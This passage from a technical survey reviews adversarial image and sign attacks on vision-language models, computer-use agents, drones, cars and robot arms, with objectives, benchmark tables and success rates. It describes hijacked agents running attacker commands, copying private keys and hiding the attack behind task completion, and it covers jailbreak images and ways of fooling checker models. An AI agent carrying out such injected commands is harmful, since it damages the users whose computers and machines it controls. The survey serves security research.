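| What the gradient passes through | The classifier | The image encoder, the conversion and the language model |

The injected image has to work with questions that the attacker can't predict. Even if it does, it may fail after someone prints and photographs it, because the optimization objective doesn't include changes of view.

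The longer target makes the task harder. Suppose the text has 12 tokens and the model picks each one at random according to its probabilities. If every correct token has a probability of 95%, the model produces the whole text correctly only 0.95¹² ≈ 54% of the time. For the whole text to be correct 94% of the time, each token needs a probability of about 99.5%.

### From a forced answer to an instruction

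An image that forces one fixed answer doesn't contain an instruction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried to give an image the same vectors as a written instruction, so that the language model would process it as text, but the modality gap kept the image's vectors too far from the text's. PandaGPT also encodes a whole image as a single vector, the same size as one token in its language model, which leaves little room for a sentence.

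They then found an indirect method, in which the optimised image makes the chatbot write the attacker's instruction as part of its first answer. That answer stays in the conversation, and the chatbot reads it again before each later reply. In their examples, the chatbot then followed the instruction while still answering questions about the picture correctly. The attack is easy to spot because the user can see the instruction in the first answer. The researchers presented sample conversations but no success rates, and they did not limit how much the picture could change.

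Bailey and colleagues came closer to hiding an instruction in the picture. They ran the model with a written instruction to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, and recorded the probabilities it gave to every possible next token. They then optimised an image to produce the same probabilities without the written instruction. When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber, although they had not trained the image on that question. With no limit on changes to the pixels, the image led the model to answer 85% of 20 test questions consistently with the false claim, compared with 100% for the written instruction. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the figure was only 5%.

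### How large an injected patch has to be

Forcing a particular output took much less. Bailey and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA with a language model of 13 billion parameters and tested three goals:

- a fixed text, which had to match exactly;
- a command to send an email containing whatever the user had typed;
- a *jailbreak*, meaning that the model complies with requests its safety training should make it refuse.

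They tested the first two goals on 1,000 user messages not used in the optimisation, and the third on 100. All the tests were digital and white-box. The table gives success rates measured at the model's output, and patch sizes as shares of the picture.

| Change to the picture | Fixed text | Email command | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Every pixel value, by up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
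| Every pixel value, by up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Patch in a fixed place, 7% | 95% | 4% | – |
| Patch in a fixed place, 20% | 100% | 92% | – |
| Patch in a random place, 51% | 98% | 0% | – |
| Patch in a random place, 80% | 99% | 36% | – |

The email command was harder because part of the output had to change with every message. Patches also had to be much larger when their position varied. A patch covering 3% of the picture in a fixed place never worked, and neither did one covering 29% in a random place. Pintor and colleagues' patches covered only 5% of the picture and often produced the target label on the classifiers used to compute them. The tasks and models differ, but making a model produce a whole text appears to require a larger patch than making it produce one label.

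The patches that had to work anywhere also developed recognisable objects and written text, although the objective didn't include either. They kept working under heavy random noise and strong JPEG compression. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the large, recognisable shapes may be what makes the attack work. If so, optimisation under difficult conditions may produce something close to a typographic attack. The researchers did not print or photograph these patches, and noise and compression reproduce only some of the ways a camera changes an image.

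In the same study, an established method that optimises a string of text added to the user's message produced the fixed text in 13.5% of cases and the email command in none. It was nearly as good as the images at jailbreaks, succeeding in 82% of cases. Optimising text is harder because an attacker has to replace one token with another, whereas a pixel can be adjusted in tiny steps by following the gradient.

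### Transfer between models

These attacks require the target model's weights. Bailey and colleagues took images that forced LLaVA to output a fixed text and tested them on another open VLM, BLIP-2. The success rate was 0%, and it was also 0% when they tested BLIP-2 images on LLaVA. They then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but in none on BLIP-2. The error on BLIP-2 did fall during the optimisation, so optimising on more models might help.

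Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether jailbreak images transfer between models, using more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised the images with the same type of objective, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. An image always worked on the model it was optimised against but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps to produce as images for one model, but they failed on every model outside the group.

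The researchers then looked for cases in which transfer should be easier:

- Four models started from identical weights, and three of them had additional training data. An image computed on the first raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first.
- When the same model simply trained for longer, the effect faded. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% or so without an attack.
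- Some developers train the connection between encoder and language model first and then train it together with the language model, while others do everything in one stage. An image computed on a one-stage model did not transfer to its two-stage version at all.
- Optimising against eight close relatives of the target gave nearly the maximum score, except when the target was the two-stage model.

An attacker targeting a closed commercial model is unlikely to have eight closely related models. An attacker targeting a product built on a published model is better placed, because the developer may have changed the weights only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to find transferable attacks despite serious efforts, but they say they are not claiming that such attacks are impossible.

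Two studies from 2026 qualify this result. In *Seeing No Evil*, jailbreak images computed on the open model Qwen-VL drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8% of attempts on average. Those models are now old, but *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, from October, tested much newer ones on 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures. Its average success rate was 66.7% across three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, about 21 points above the best earlier method. Current commercial models are therefore not immune to images computed on other models.

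The October attack, however, appears to be aimed at making a model see the target picture in place of the source. Bailey and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023, noting that the attacks known to transfer between VLMs changed the perceived content of a picture, while their own tried to hide instructions in it. A plausible reason is that different models must represent dogs in broadly similar ways to recognise them. A particular sequence of words depends much more on how one language model responds to the vectors from one encoder. The evidence so far shows substantial transfer to current models for false perception, some transfer to older models for jailbreaks, and almost none for text of the attacker's choice.

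Written instructions largely avoid the problem, since the attacker doesn't compute them from any model's weights. In tests with real objects, Li and Chen used GPT-4o-mini to suggest where to put the writing. The attack succeeded in 55.8% of pictures on GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wasn't used in the planning.

### The three attacks compared

| | Classic patch | Typographic attack | Optimised image injection |
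|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of the target or a substitute, or many queries | None, if the model can read | Weights of the target or very close relatives |
| Visibility to people | Conspicuous, though it can resemble a natural picture | Readable; fainter writing works less often | Can be almost invisible as a faint change; conspicuous as a patch |
| Transfer | Partial; rarely gives the chosen label on unseen classifiers | Works on different models without recomputing | Almost none for a chosen text |
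| Tolerance of cameras | Good in favourable conditions, if the attacker allows for them | Good while the writing stays legible | Patches survived digital noise and compression; no camera tests in these studies |
| Usual goal | A wrong label, or a missed or invented object | A wrong label, a chosen text or an action | A chosen text, which may be a command |

For an attacker without the model's weights, writing the instructions as text in the image works better in nearly every respect except concealment. Optimised images make most sense against open models and where a person might look at the picture before the model does.

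### False perception or prompt injection

The table also helps decide when a patch counts as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction in the material it is processing as if its user had given it. A patch counts as injection if it replaces or adds to the user's task. If the model keeps working on that task with a false idea of the scene, the patch has only corrupted its perception. The physical form of the patch doesn't matter, since a printed square could do either.

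One way to distinguish a patch that causes a perception error from one that overrides the user's question is to ask a different question. Suppose a patch lies on a table next to a banana. If the VLM says there is a toaster on the table but correctly counts the chairs, the patch has caused a perception error. If it answers both questions with the same web address, the patch has overridden them.

By this test, the paper labels used against CLIP corrupted perception, as do images that make a model see a different picture. Bailey and colleagues' fixed-text images count as injection because they overrode nearly every request. The user's request loses its effect just as it would with a readable instruction, even though the pixels contain no instruction that anyone could read. The image that imitated the written claim about the Eiffel Tower came close to being a literal instruction.

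In a borderline case from Li and Chen's experiments, a whiteboard in a suburban street carries an instruction to call the place a library, and the user asks the model to describe what it sees. Li and Chen sort the possible answers into four groups. If the model states flatly that this is a library, they class the answer as following the instruction. If it says that the scene looks like a library from outside, they class the answer as a shift in its understanding of the scene. The third group contains answers that describe the street and mention the text on the whiteboard, and the fourth contains answers that ignore the whiteboard.

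In the second answer, the model may have obeyed the whiteboard's instruction and phrased its answer cautiously, or it may have taken the writing as evidence about the building, as a person might with a real library sign. Because the user asked for a description of the scene, either process could produce the same false description. Asking about something unrelated, such as the number of parked cars, would help distinguish them only if the whiteboard's instruction also applied to that answer. Li and Chen count the first two groups as successes, so their rates of 52–56% are an upper limit on how often the model followed the instruction.

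## Image patches on the screens of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent turns a vision-language model's text into clicks, keystrokes and commands, so an image that controls the text may also control the computer. The agent repeats one cycle until it finishes its task:

1. The software takes a screenshot.
2. The model receives the screenshot, the user's request and a record of earlier steps, and writes a reply.
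3. An *action parser*, which is an ordinary program, searches the reply for an action in the required format, such as a click on a certain button.
4. The software carries out the action.
5. The software takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write one cycle as

yₜ = M(Iₜ ⊕ δ, b, hₜ),  aₜ = P(yₜ),  Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ)

At each step, a computer-use agent's model receives a screenshot, the user's task and the history, and writes a reply. A parser extracts an action from the reply, and that action can change the computer's state. A patch in the screenshot that changes the reply but not the action has no effect on the computer. If a patch does change the computer's state, the damage can last after the patch has left the screen.

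Many agents also use a *screen parser*, which draws numbered boxes around buttons and links before the model sees the screenshot. The model can then output "click 21" instead of coordinates.

### What happens to a patch on a screen

Nobody has to print or photograph this kind of patch. A browser draws the image file, and the agent's software copies the pixel values from the screen. The patch can still change on the way:

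- The website may compress the uploaded file.
- The browser may rescale the image to fit a column.
- Part of the image may lie outside the visible window.
- A banner or a longer headline may push the image down the page.
- The software may resize the whole screenshot for the model. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), for example, uses an agent program that fixes every screenshot at 1280 × 720 pixels. On a screen 1920 pixels wide, this would shrink an image from 600 pixels across to 400.

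Most of these steps give the same result every time for the same page, browser and window, so an attacker can reproduce them exactly, unlike daylight or a moving camera. If the patch always appears in the same place, the attacker doesn't have to average over positions either. Bailey and colleagues' patches, for example, could be much smaller when their position was fixed. One likely reason is that the image encoder cuts the screenshot into tiles, so moving a patch by half a tile changes the contents of every tile it touches.

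### Malicious image patches

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested whether *malicious image patches*, faintly altered regions of the screen, could take over an agent in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate Windows. The agent used the 11-billion-parameter open model Llama 3.2 Vision and could run any Python code the model wrote. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen, either in the middle of the desktop background or as the picture in a social media post.

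The researchers used the target-text objective from the previous section, with one of two short harmful programs as the text. One program exhausted the computer's memory and the other opened an explicit website. The screen parser has no usable gradient, so they ran it first and optimised the patch on the screenshot with the numbered boxes already in place. The patch couldn't overlap any box or change what the parser found.

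An attack counted as successful only if the model's reply matched the program exactly. The table gives the range over the two programs and two locations. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Patch optimised on | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request and one screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
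| One request and one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request and one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | The same, with a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | New screens, after earlier steps in a task (social media only) | 42–67% | 38–45% |

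Averaging over many screens therefore fixed the patch's complete failure on new screens, as it does for a universal sticker. But the new screens differed only in what surrounded the patch. The desktop icons moved but never covered it, and the post with the patch always came first in the feed. The tests provide little evidence about a patch that appears elsewhere on the screen.

The patches' success also depended on the model. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it produced the harmful program at least nine times out of ten on each. It failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction training, even though the instruction-trained version of that model was among the three. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly failed to transfer jailbreak images between closely related models.

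Aichberger and colleagues argue that even rare successes would matter. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could repost the patch and spread it like a computer worm, but they did not build such a worm. The risk is lower if most people use models that the patch was not computed on, because its success rate on those may be practically zero.

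### From the target text to a changed computer

Aichberger and colleagues judged success by the model's reply, assuming that the agent would then run the program. Liu and colleagues measured what happened afterwards. They combined 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks into 120 cases, and ran each case on five open models, for a total of 600 runs. The goals included copying a private key, altering a configuration file and stopping a service, all inside isolated virtual machines. The pages imitated a software project page and a Chinese programming blog.

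They used three measures of success:

- **Target text:** the model's reply contains the whole of the attacker's command.
- **Accepted action:** the parser recognises the intended action, which is to open a terminal and enter the command.
- **Changed environment:** a check of the virtual machine afterwards finds the change that the attacker wanted.

| Model | Target text | Accepted action | Changed environment |
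|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The model that most reliably produced the target text never changed the environment. UI-TARS tended to click in the wrong place or repeat actions, while EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page instead of acting. Some of this protection comes from the agents operating the computer poorly, so it could disappear as they improve. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes, and without it the overall rate falls from 20.3% to 11.5%.

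The drop from 84.5% to 47.0% is hard to attribute to the parser alone because Liu and colleagues describe the text measure in some places as an offline test on stored screenshots and in others as part of the online cases. If it was offline, the drop also includes the effects of rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes, which they name as a general cause of failure.

The set-up favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues computed each patch using the model it was meant to attack and kept it at a fixed place on the page. All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, so the harmful action began in the same way as the legitimate one. In one successful run, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing a program, so a user who checked only whether the agent had finished the task might not have noticed the attack.

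In a separate test of position, the patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at the position used in training, but in none of 96 attempts across eight shifted positions around it. Random patches did not reliably produce the text, so an unusual picture on the page was not enough to produce it.

An attacker can partly overcome this dependence on position by optimising the image over many rearranged versions of a page, as Han, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* with images such as product photographs. This resembles EOT, but the page's layout and the products around the image vary instead of the camera. The image has to make the agent choose the attacker's product wherever it appears. Forcing the fixed reply "click 21" would not be enough, because the product may be number 21 on one page and number 14 on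 the next.

Their images succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, measured by the action the browser carried out, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. The tests covered six models and 2,250 tasks, with white-box access during optimisation. The goal was easier than AgentHijack's, because a shopping agent has to choose some product anyway, whereas a terminal command has to be correct in every character. The high success rate therefore shows that a patch can tolerate layout changes, but not that a patch carrying a command could tolerate them equally well.

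### How errors pass between components

Some agents contain several models, and an attacker may be able to reach the main one through another. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, using 200 attacks on web agents in mock shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The attacker could alter one listing or post, for example to make the agent report a false price or put the wrong item in the basket. Each test started on the altered page, so the agent was certain to encounter the change.

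They drew each agent as a graph, with an arrow wherever one component passes its output to another, and gave each arrow e a weight

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here c is the output sent along the arrow. AdvIn(c) is 1 if c would lead to the attacker's goal, assuming every later component followed it perfectly, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 80% of a component's captions would lead to the attacker's goal if followed, and the main model follows half of those. The arrow into the main model has a weight of 0.8 and the arrow out of it has a weight of 0.4, so the main model has stopped half of the attack.

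Wu and colleagues attacked an agent in which an open captioning model described the pictures for GPT-4o, which chose the actions. GPT-4o was closed, but the captioner's weights were available, so they could use a white-box attack on the captioner to compute a faint change to a single picture that made up less than 5% of the page's pixels. The captioner then wrote the attacker's text in 92% of cases, and the agent reached the attacker's goal in 31%. Readable text in the listing, without any altered picture, succeeded in 40%. With the older GPT-4V in place of GPT-4o, the attack through the captioner succeeded in 67% of cases.

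Wu and colleagues then added a component to check the main model's work: either an *evaluator*, which reviews a finished attempt and can trigger another, or a *value function*, which scores several possible actions so that the agent can choose the best. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent reached the attacker's goal.

| Components attacked | With an evaluator | With a value function |
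|---|---|---|
| Main model, with no checking component present | 31% | 31% |
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Main model and checking component | 36% | 38% |
| Checking component only | 8% | 8% |

A second model, used as a checker, stopped some attacks when it didn't receive the altered picture's false caption. When it also received the caption, the agent became less safe than it was with no checker. The checker then approved more harmful attempts, rejected some good ones and sometimes advised the main model to do what the attacker wanted. A checker therefore helps only if the attacker can't influence it through the same image.

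### Instructions the agent can read

The patches described so far contain no readable instructions, but an attacker can also display a pop-up or send an email that tells the agent what to do. In VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues built 306 such cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. Some of the agents tested could control the whole computer, while others could use only a browser. A vote among three language models decided whether an agent had attempted the harmful task and whether it had completed it. The result matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions.

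The table gives the share of harmful tasks that the agents completed, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole computer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Whole computer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
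| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for whole-computer agents to protections that Anthropic builds into its agent software. These protections may be part of the reason, but the two kinds of agent also faced different cases. The browser agents could read the injected text in the page's code as well as in the image, so their results do not measure the effect of the image alone.

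The user's request also had a large effect on whether the agent attempted the harmful task. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent tested by Cao and colleagues attempted it in 96.7% of cases when asked to reply to emails, compared with 16.7% when asked to summarise them. Sending information to someone is a normal part of replying but not of summarising. The same effect may have helped the patches in AgentHijack, where every harmless task already used a terminal.

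On phones, an attack can also appear while the agent is working. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) ran agents on simulated Android phones with 14 apps. Of the 110 cases, 75 interrupted the agent with a misleading pop-up window or text message. Another 11 placed sensitive information on the phone beforehand, and in 24 the user's own request was harmful. A language model used the agent's actions and screenshots to judge the results.

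Their main measure, the *vulnerability rate*, leaves out cases in which the agent failed through lack of ability:

vulnerability rate = (full attack successes + partial attack successes) / (all cases − ordinary failures)

GPT-5's rate is (6 + 6) / (110 − 37), or about 16.4%. Most of the other agents scored between about 40% and 55%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 55.1%. The rate does not measure resistance to injected content alone, because 24 cases involved a harmful user and no injection.

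GPT-5 was the most resistant model in GhostEI-Bench, yet it completed 84–97% of the harmful tasks in VPI-Bench's shopping, travel and news pop-ups. The two benchmarks use different agent software, goals and definitions of success, so a low rate on one is weak evidence of safety on the other. Results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B also varied widely between attacks. Its vulnerability rate in GhostEI-Bench was 47.0%, but the optimised patches in AgentHijack never changed its environment.

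Chen and colleagues also tested whether an agent was safer when it reviewed its own actions. Self-review lowered GPT-4o's vulnerability rate from 54.9% to 48.8%. The attacks were not designed to fool the review step, so the result is comparable to the case in Wu and colleagues' experiment that was favourable to the defender, where the attacker did not target the checker.

Attacks that use readable text can also be improved through repeated revision. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in or security notices, with the harmful link visible only in the page's code. A language model rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the targeted defence. Agents then completed the attacker's final action in about 92% of cases, averaged across 21 combinations of agent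 type and defence. The study excluded changes to individual pixels, and its attacker could query the defended agent before the real attempt.

### Closed agents in 2026

The evidence on optimised patches comes mostly from open models, because computing a patch requires the weights. The commercial models in VPI-Bench and GhostEI-Bench date from 2025 or earlier and were tested with readable attacks rather than optimised patches. Newer studies only partly fill the gap. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that all five mobile agents it tested followed instructions hidden in realistic user-generated content, but the only closed model among them was GPT-4o-mini. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* tests the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with distracting interface elements added to the screen instead of optimised pixels.

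Studies that use optimised pixels on closed models tend to measure how the model describes an image, rather than what an agent does after seeing it. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the attacked model captions both the altered picture and the picture it is meant to resemble, and GPT-4o judges how similar the captions are. A high score on such a test does not mean that an agent would click or type anything for the attacker. The October attack on newer closed models, described in the previous section, has the same limitation.

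Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring this, though on models from 2024. They used several versions of CLIP to compute faint changes to pictures, then tested the altered pictures on agents built on GPT-4o, without access to its weights. The agent reached the attacker's goal in 10% of cases when it saw only the screenshot, and in 19% when GPT-4o first wrote a caption for each picture. In a simplified test, the attack worked better when the picture filled more of the screen and when no other text described it. A phone showing one large photograph may therefore be an easier target than a crowded shopping page.

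Attacks that make a model misperceive an image transfer between models better than attacks that make it output an exact text. An attacker without access to the model's weights therefore probably has a better chance of making a shopping agent buy the wrong item than of making an agent issue a specific terminal command. None of these studies tested an optimised patch on a closed 2026 model and counted the agent's actions, so the success rate on current commercial agents is unknown.

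## Printed signs and patches against robots, drones and cars that use language models

Unlike a computer-use agent, a robot, drone or car takes in its surroundings through a camera, so attacks on its model lose effectiveness for the same reasons as patches on road signs and T-shirts. Researchers have attacked these machines with both signs people can read and computed patches.

### How a model moves a machine

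In some machines, a VLM works as a planner. The software sends it a camera picture and a question, the model answers in text, and a conventional controller carries out the answer. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked three systems of this type:

- In an emergency, a drone photographs two rooftops and the model chooses the safer one to land on.
- DriveLM, a driving system, sends the model pictures from six cameras with a series of questions about the scene. The answers lead to an action, such as braking or turning left.
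- CloudTrack helps a drone follow a car. A detector finds the cars in view, and the model checks which of them fits a written description, such as a patrol car from a particular police department.

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model skips the written answer and produces motor commands. It receives a camera picture and an instruction such as "pick up the cup". As Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, explain, a model for a typical robot arm outputs seven values at each step:

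A = [ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper]

The three ΔP values move the arm's gripper, the three ΔR values turn it, and the last value opens or closes it. The model divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and picks one, much as a classifier picks a label. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the model picks the next movement. An early error therefore changes the next picture, as it does in a lane-keeping system.

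### Choosing the words and colours of a sign

Holding up a sign with an instruction doesn't always work. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go. The same word in different colours made it drive on. They therefore searched for wording and appearance together, by looking for the sign π that maximises

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ]

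Iᵢ is a picture of the scene, p is the question the machine's software sends to the model, f is the model and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The function g pastes the sign into the picture with a mask, as in an ordinary patch attack, and summing over many pictures makes the sign universal. In this scenario, the attacker knows the question and can query the model but cannot access its weights.

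The search has two stages. In the first, a language model suggests short phrases, and the program tests each one on the training pictures in plain, high-contrast colours. The language model then uses the scores to suggest better phrases. In the second stage, the program chooses the phrase and colours together. It samples many combinations, keeps the best, samples more combinations close to those and repeats.

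Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller open model. The table gives the share of answers that matched the attacker's target on pictures the program had not used in the search.

| System | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
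| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o's rates were almost the same on the pictures used in the search, at 72.8%, 81.8% and 92.0%. The first version of *CHAI* gave the landing figure as 68.1%, and UC Santa Cruz's account of the work, *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), still uses that number. InternVL often gave the wrong answer even without a sign, so on DriveLM the sign added only 18 percentage points.

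These were all still pictures with digitally added signs. The DriveLM pictures were real street photographs, while the drone pictures came from a simulator.

The choice of words mattered more than the colours. The landing attack on GPT-4o succeeded 6.3% of the time with a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours, 25.5% with phrases from the search in plain colours, and 72.8% with the full method. On CloudTrack, the three rates were 0%, 86.5% and 92.0%. The plain-colour test used every phrase the search had found, whereas the full method could pick the best one, so some of the full method's gain over plain colours may come from wording.

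Signs optimised for individual landing pictures had a success rate of 84.4% on those pictures but only 48.4% on new ones, compared with about 71% for the universal sign. Older patches optimised for a narrow range of views show the same trade-off.

### From still pictures to a moving machine

Burbano and colleagues also tested the landing attack in AirSim, a drone simulator, where the drone landed on whichever of two roofs the model chose. One roof was clear and the other was covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a sign on the debris-covered roof described it as safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

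This is higher than the rate on still pictures, but the simulation repeated one flight path over one pair of roofs, and the hazard was debris instead of people. The simulation shows that the attack can keep working as the height, angle and light change, but not that it works better on a moving drone.

For the physical test, the researchers printed signs on paper and photographed them with the camera on a small robotic car. They put a second car in its way, so the correct command was to stop, but the signs told it to go ahead. The table shows the share of photographs for which the model gave the command the attacker wanted.

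| Model | No sign | Sign on the car ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The paper counts an attack as successful if it makes the car move forward and collide. However, its evaluation describes photographs taken in different positions and lighting, and does not give a number of collisions. UC Santa Cruz reports that the printed signs did override the car's navigation.

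In one answer, GPT-4o described the obstacle and mentioned that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe. The model had therefore detected the obstacle, and the sign affected how it responded. The attack on CloudTrack is closer to an ordinary typographic attack, because a police department's name on a civilian car made the model misidentify the car.

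### Choosing where the writing goes

Burbano and colleagues marked the possible sign positions by hand. *SceneTAP* (2024) instead uses a VLM to plan the text and its position, so the writing fits its surroundings. On three open models, its average success rate was 56.6%, compared with about 39% for text in the centre or margin of the picture and 26.0% with no attack. On GPT-4o it reached 33.8%, about 18 points above the rate with no attack.

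*SceneTAP* plans a separate attack for each picture and was less successful at controlling a machine's commands. When Burbano and colleagues adapted it to their three systems, it changed GPT-4o's answer in 77.0% of CloudTrack pictures but only 6.3% of landing pictures. The comparison favours their own method, which they designed for these tasks.

Li and Chen looked for a position in the room or street itself, rather than in a picture of it. Their method chooses a whiteboard's or poster's place and orientation, six numbers in all, by maximising

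J(Θ, φ) = Y(Θ, φ) − λV(Θ)

Θ is the object's position and orientation, and φ is the text on it. Y is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. V is a penalty for implausible placement, such as a whiteboard floating in the air, and λ is the weight of that penalty. A second VLM estimates the penalty by checking whether the object has proper support, a sensible angle and lighting that matches the scene.

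Each test of a new position requires slow queries to a model, so the program also learns from positions it has already tried. It gives each earlier position i a similarity

Sᵢ(Θ) = exp(−dₚ²/σₚ² − dᵣ²/σᵣ²)

where dₚ is the distance between the old and new positions, dᵣ is the difference in angle, and the σ values set how quickly the similarity falls. If the new position resembles earlier ones closely enough, the program predicts its success from a weighted average of their results. Suppose an earlier success has a similarity of 0.6 and an earlier failure 0.2. The predicted success is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If nothing similar is in the memory, the program queries the model.

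Li and Chen tested this in a simulated office, home and suburban street. They used separate models to plan and judge each attack so that the attacks wouldn't be tailored to the judge. The table averages the results over the three scenes and gives the range for two camera routes.

| Planning model | Model attacked | One suggested position | Best of four random plausible positions | Planner with memory |
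|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 51.8–54.1% | 56.0–56.1% | 63.4–65.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4–52.8% | 55.3–56.5% | 64.9–66.5% |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8–32.5% | 41.0–42.1% | 57.5–61.5% |

Position made the largest difference against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest model attacked. Planning the position well roughly doubled the success rate against that model. Attacks still succeeded 55–57% of the time under simulated motion blur.

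The physical tests did not use the full planner, because a person positioned the object from GPT-4o-mini's suggestions. The 216 test pictures included copies that the researchers had blurred, cropped, rotated or recoloured. By scene, the success rates were:

| Real scene | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 76.3% | 56.0% |
| Office | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| Street | 50.3% | 43.3% |

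Li and Chen suggest that uncontrolled light and more complex surroundings made the street a harder setting. They scored only the models' descriptions of the scenes, which no robot received or acted on.

### Patches that disturb a robot arm

An attacker can compute a patch against a VLA model with the usual gradient method, but a wrong label alone may achieve little. If the correct movement is step 100 and the model picks step 101, the arm moves almost as it should. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the model's average predicted movement along each axis,

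y_soft = Σₖ P(k) · k/256

where P(k) is the probability of step k. They then looked for the patch that minimises

L = E[ (y_soft − y_far)² ]

y_far is the end of the range furthest from the correct movement. If the correct step is 100, that is step 256. Shifting probability from step 100 to step 101 hardly reduces L, while shifting it to step 250 reduces it a lot. A second objective pushes the gripper in a wrong direction, and a third makes the model output a chosen movement. The program also applies random rotations and shears to the patch, a limited form of EOT.

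The tests used OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on simulated tasks such as picking up and moving household objects. The robot failed in 23.5% of attempts on average without a patch, and in 28.3% with random noise. The strongest patches made it fail every time.

An ordinary objective that only pushed the model away from the correct label did nearly as well, with failure rates above 99%. The new objective did better when Wang and colleagues computed patches on an OpenVLA model trained on real-world data and tested them on versions trained in simulation. In one group of tasks, the failure rate was 56.4% with the ordinary objective and still 100% with the new one. All these versions came from the same original model, so the test covered transfer only between closely related models.

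Some of the patches came to look like robot arm joints. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on only a few kinds of robot, seen from a few camera positions, so a joint-like shape could mislead them about where the arm was.

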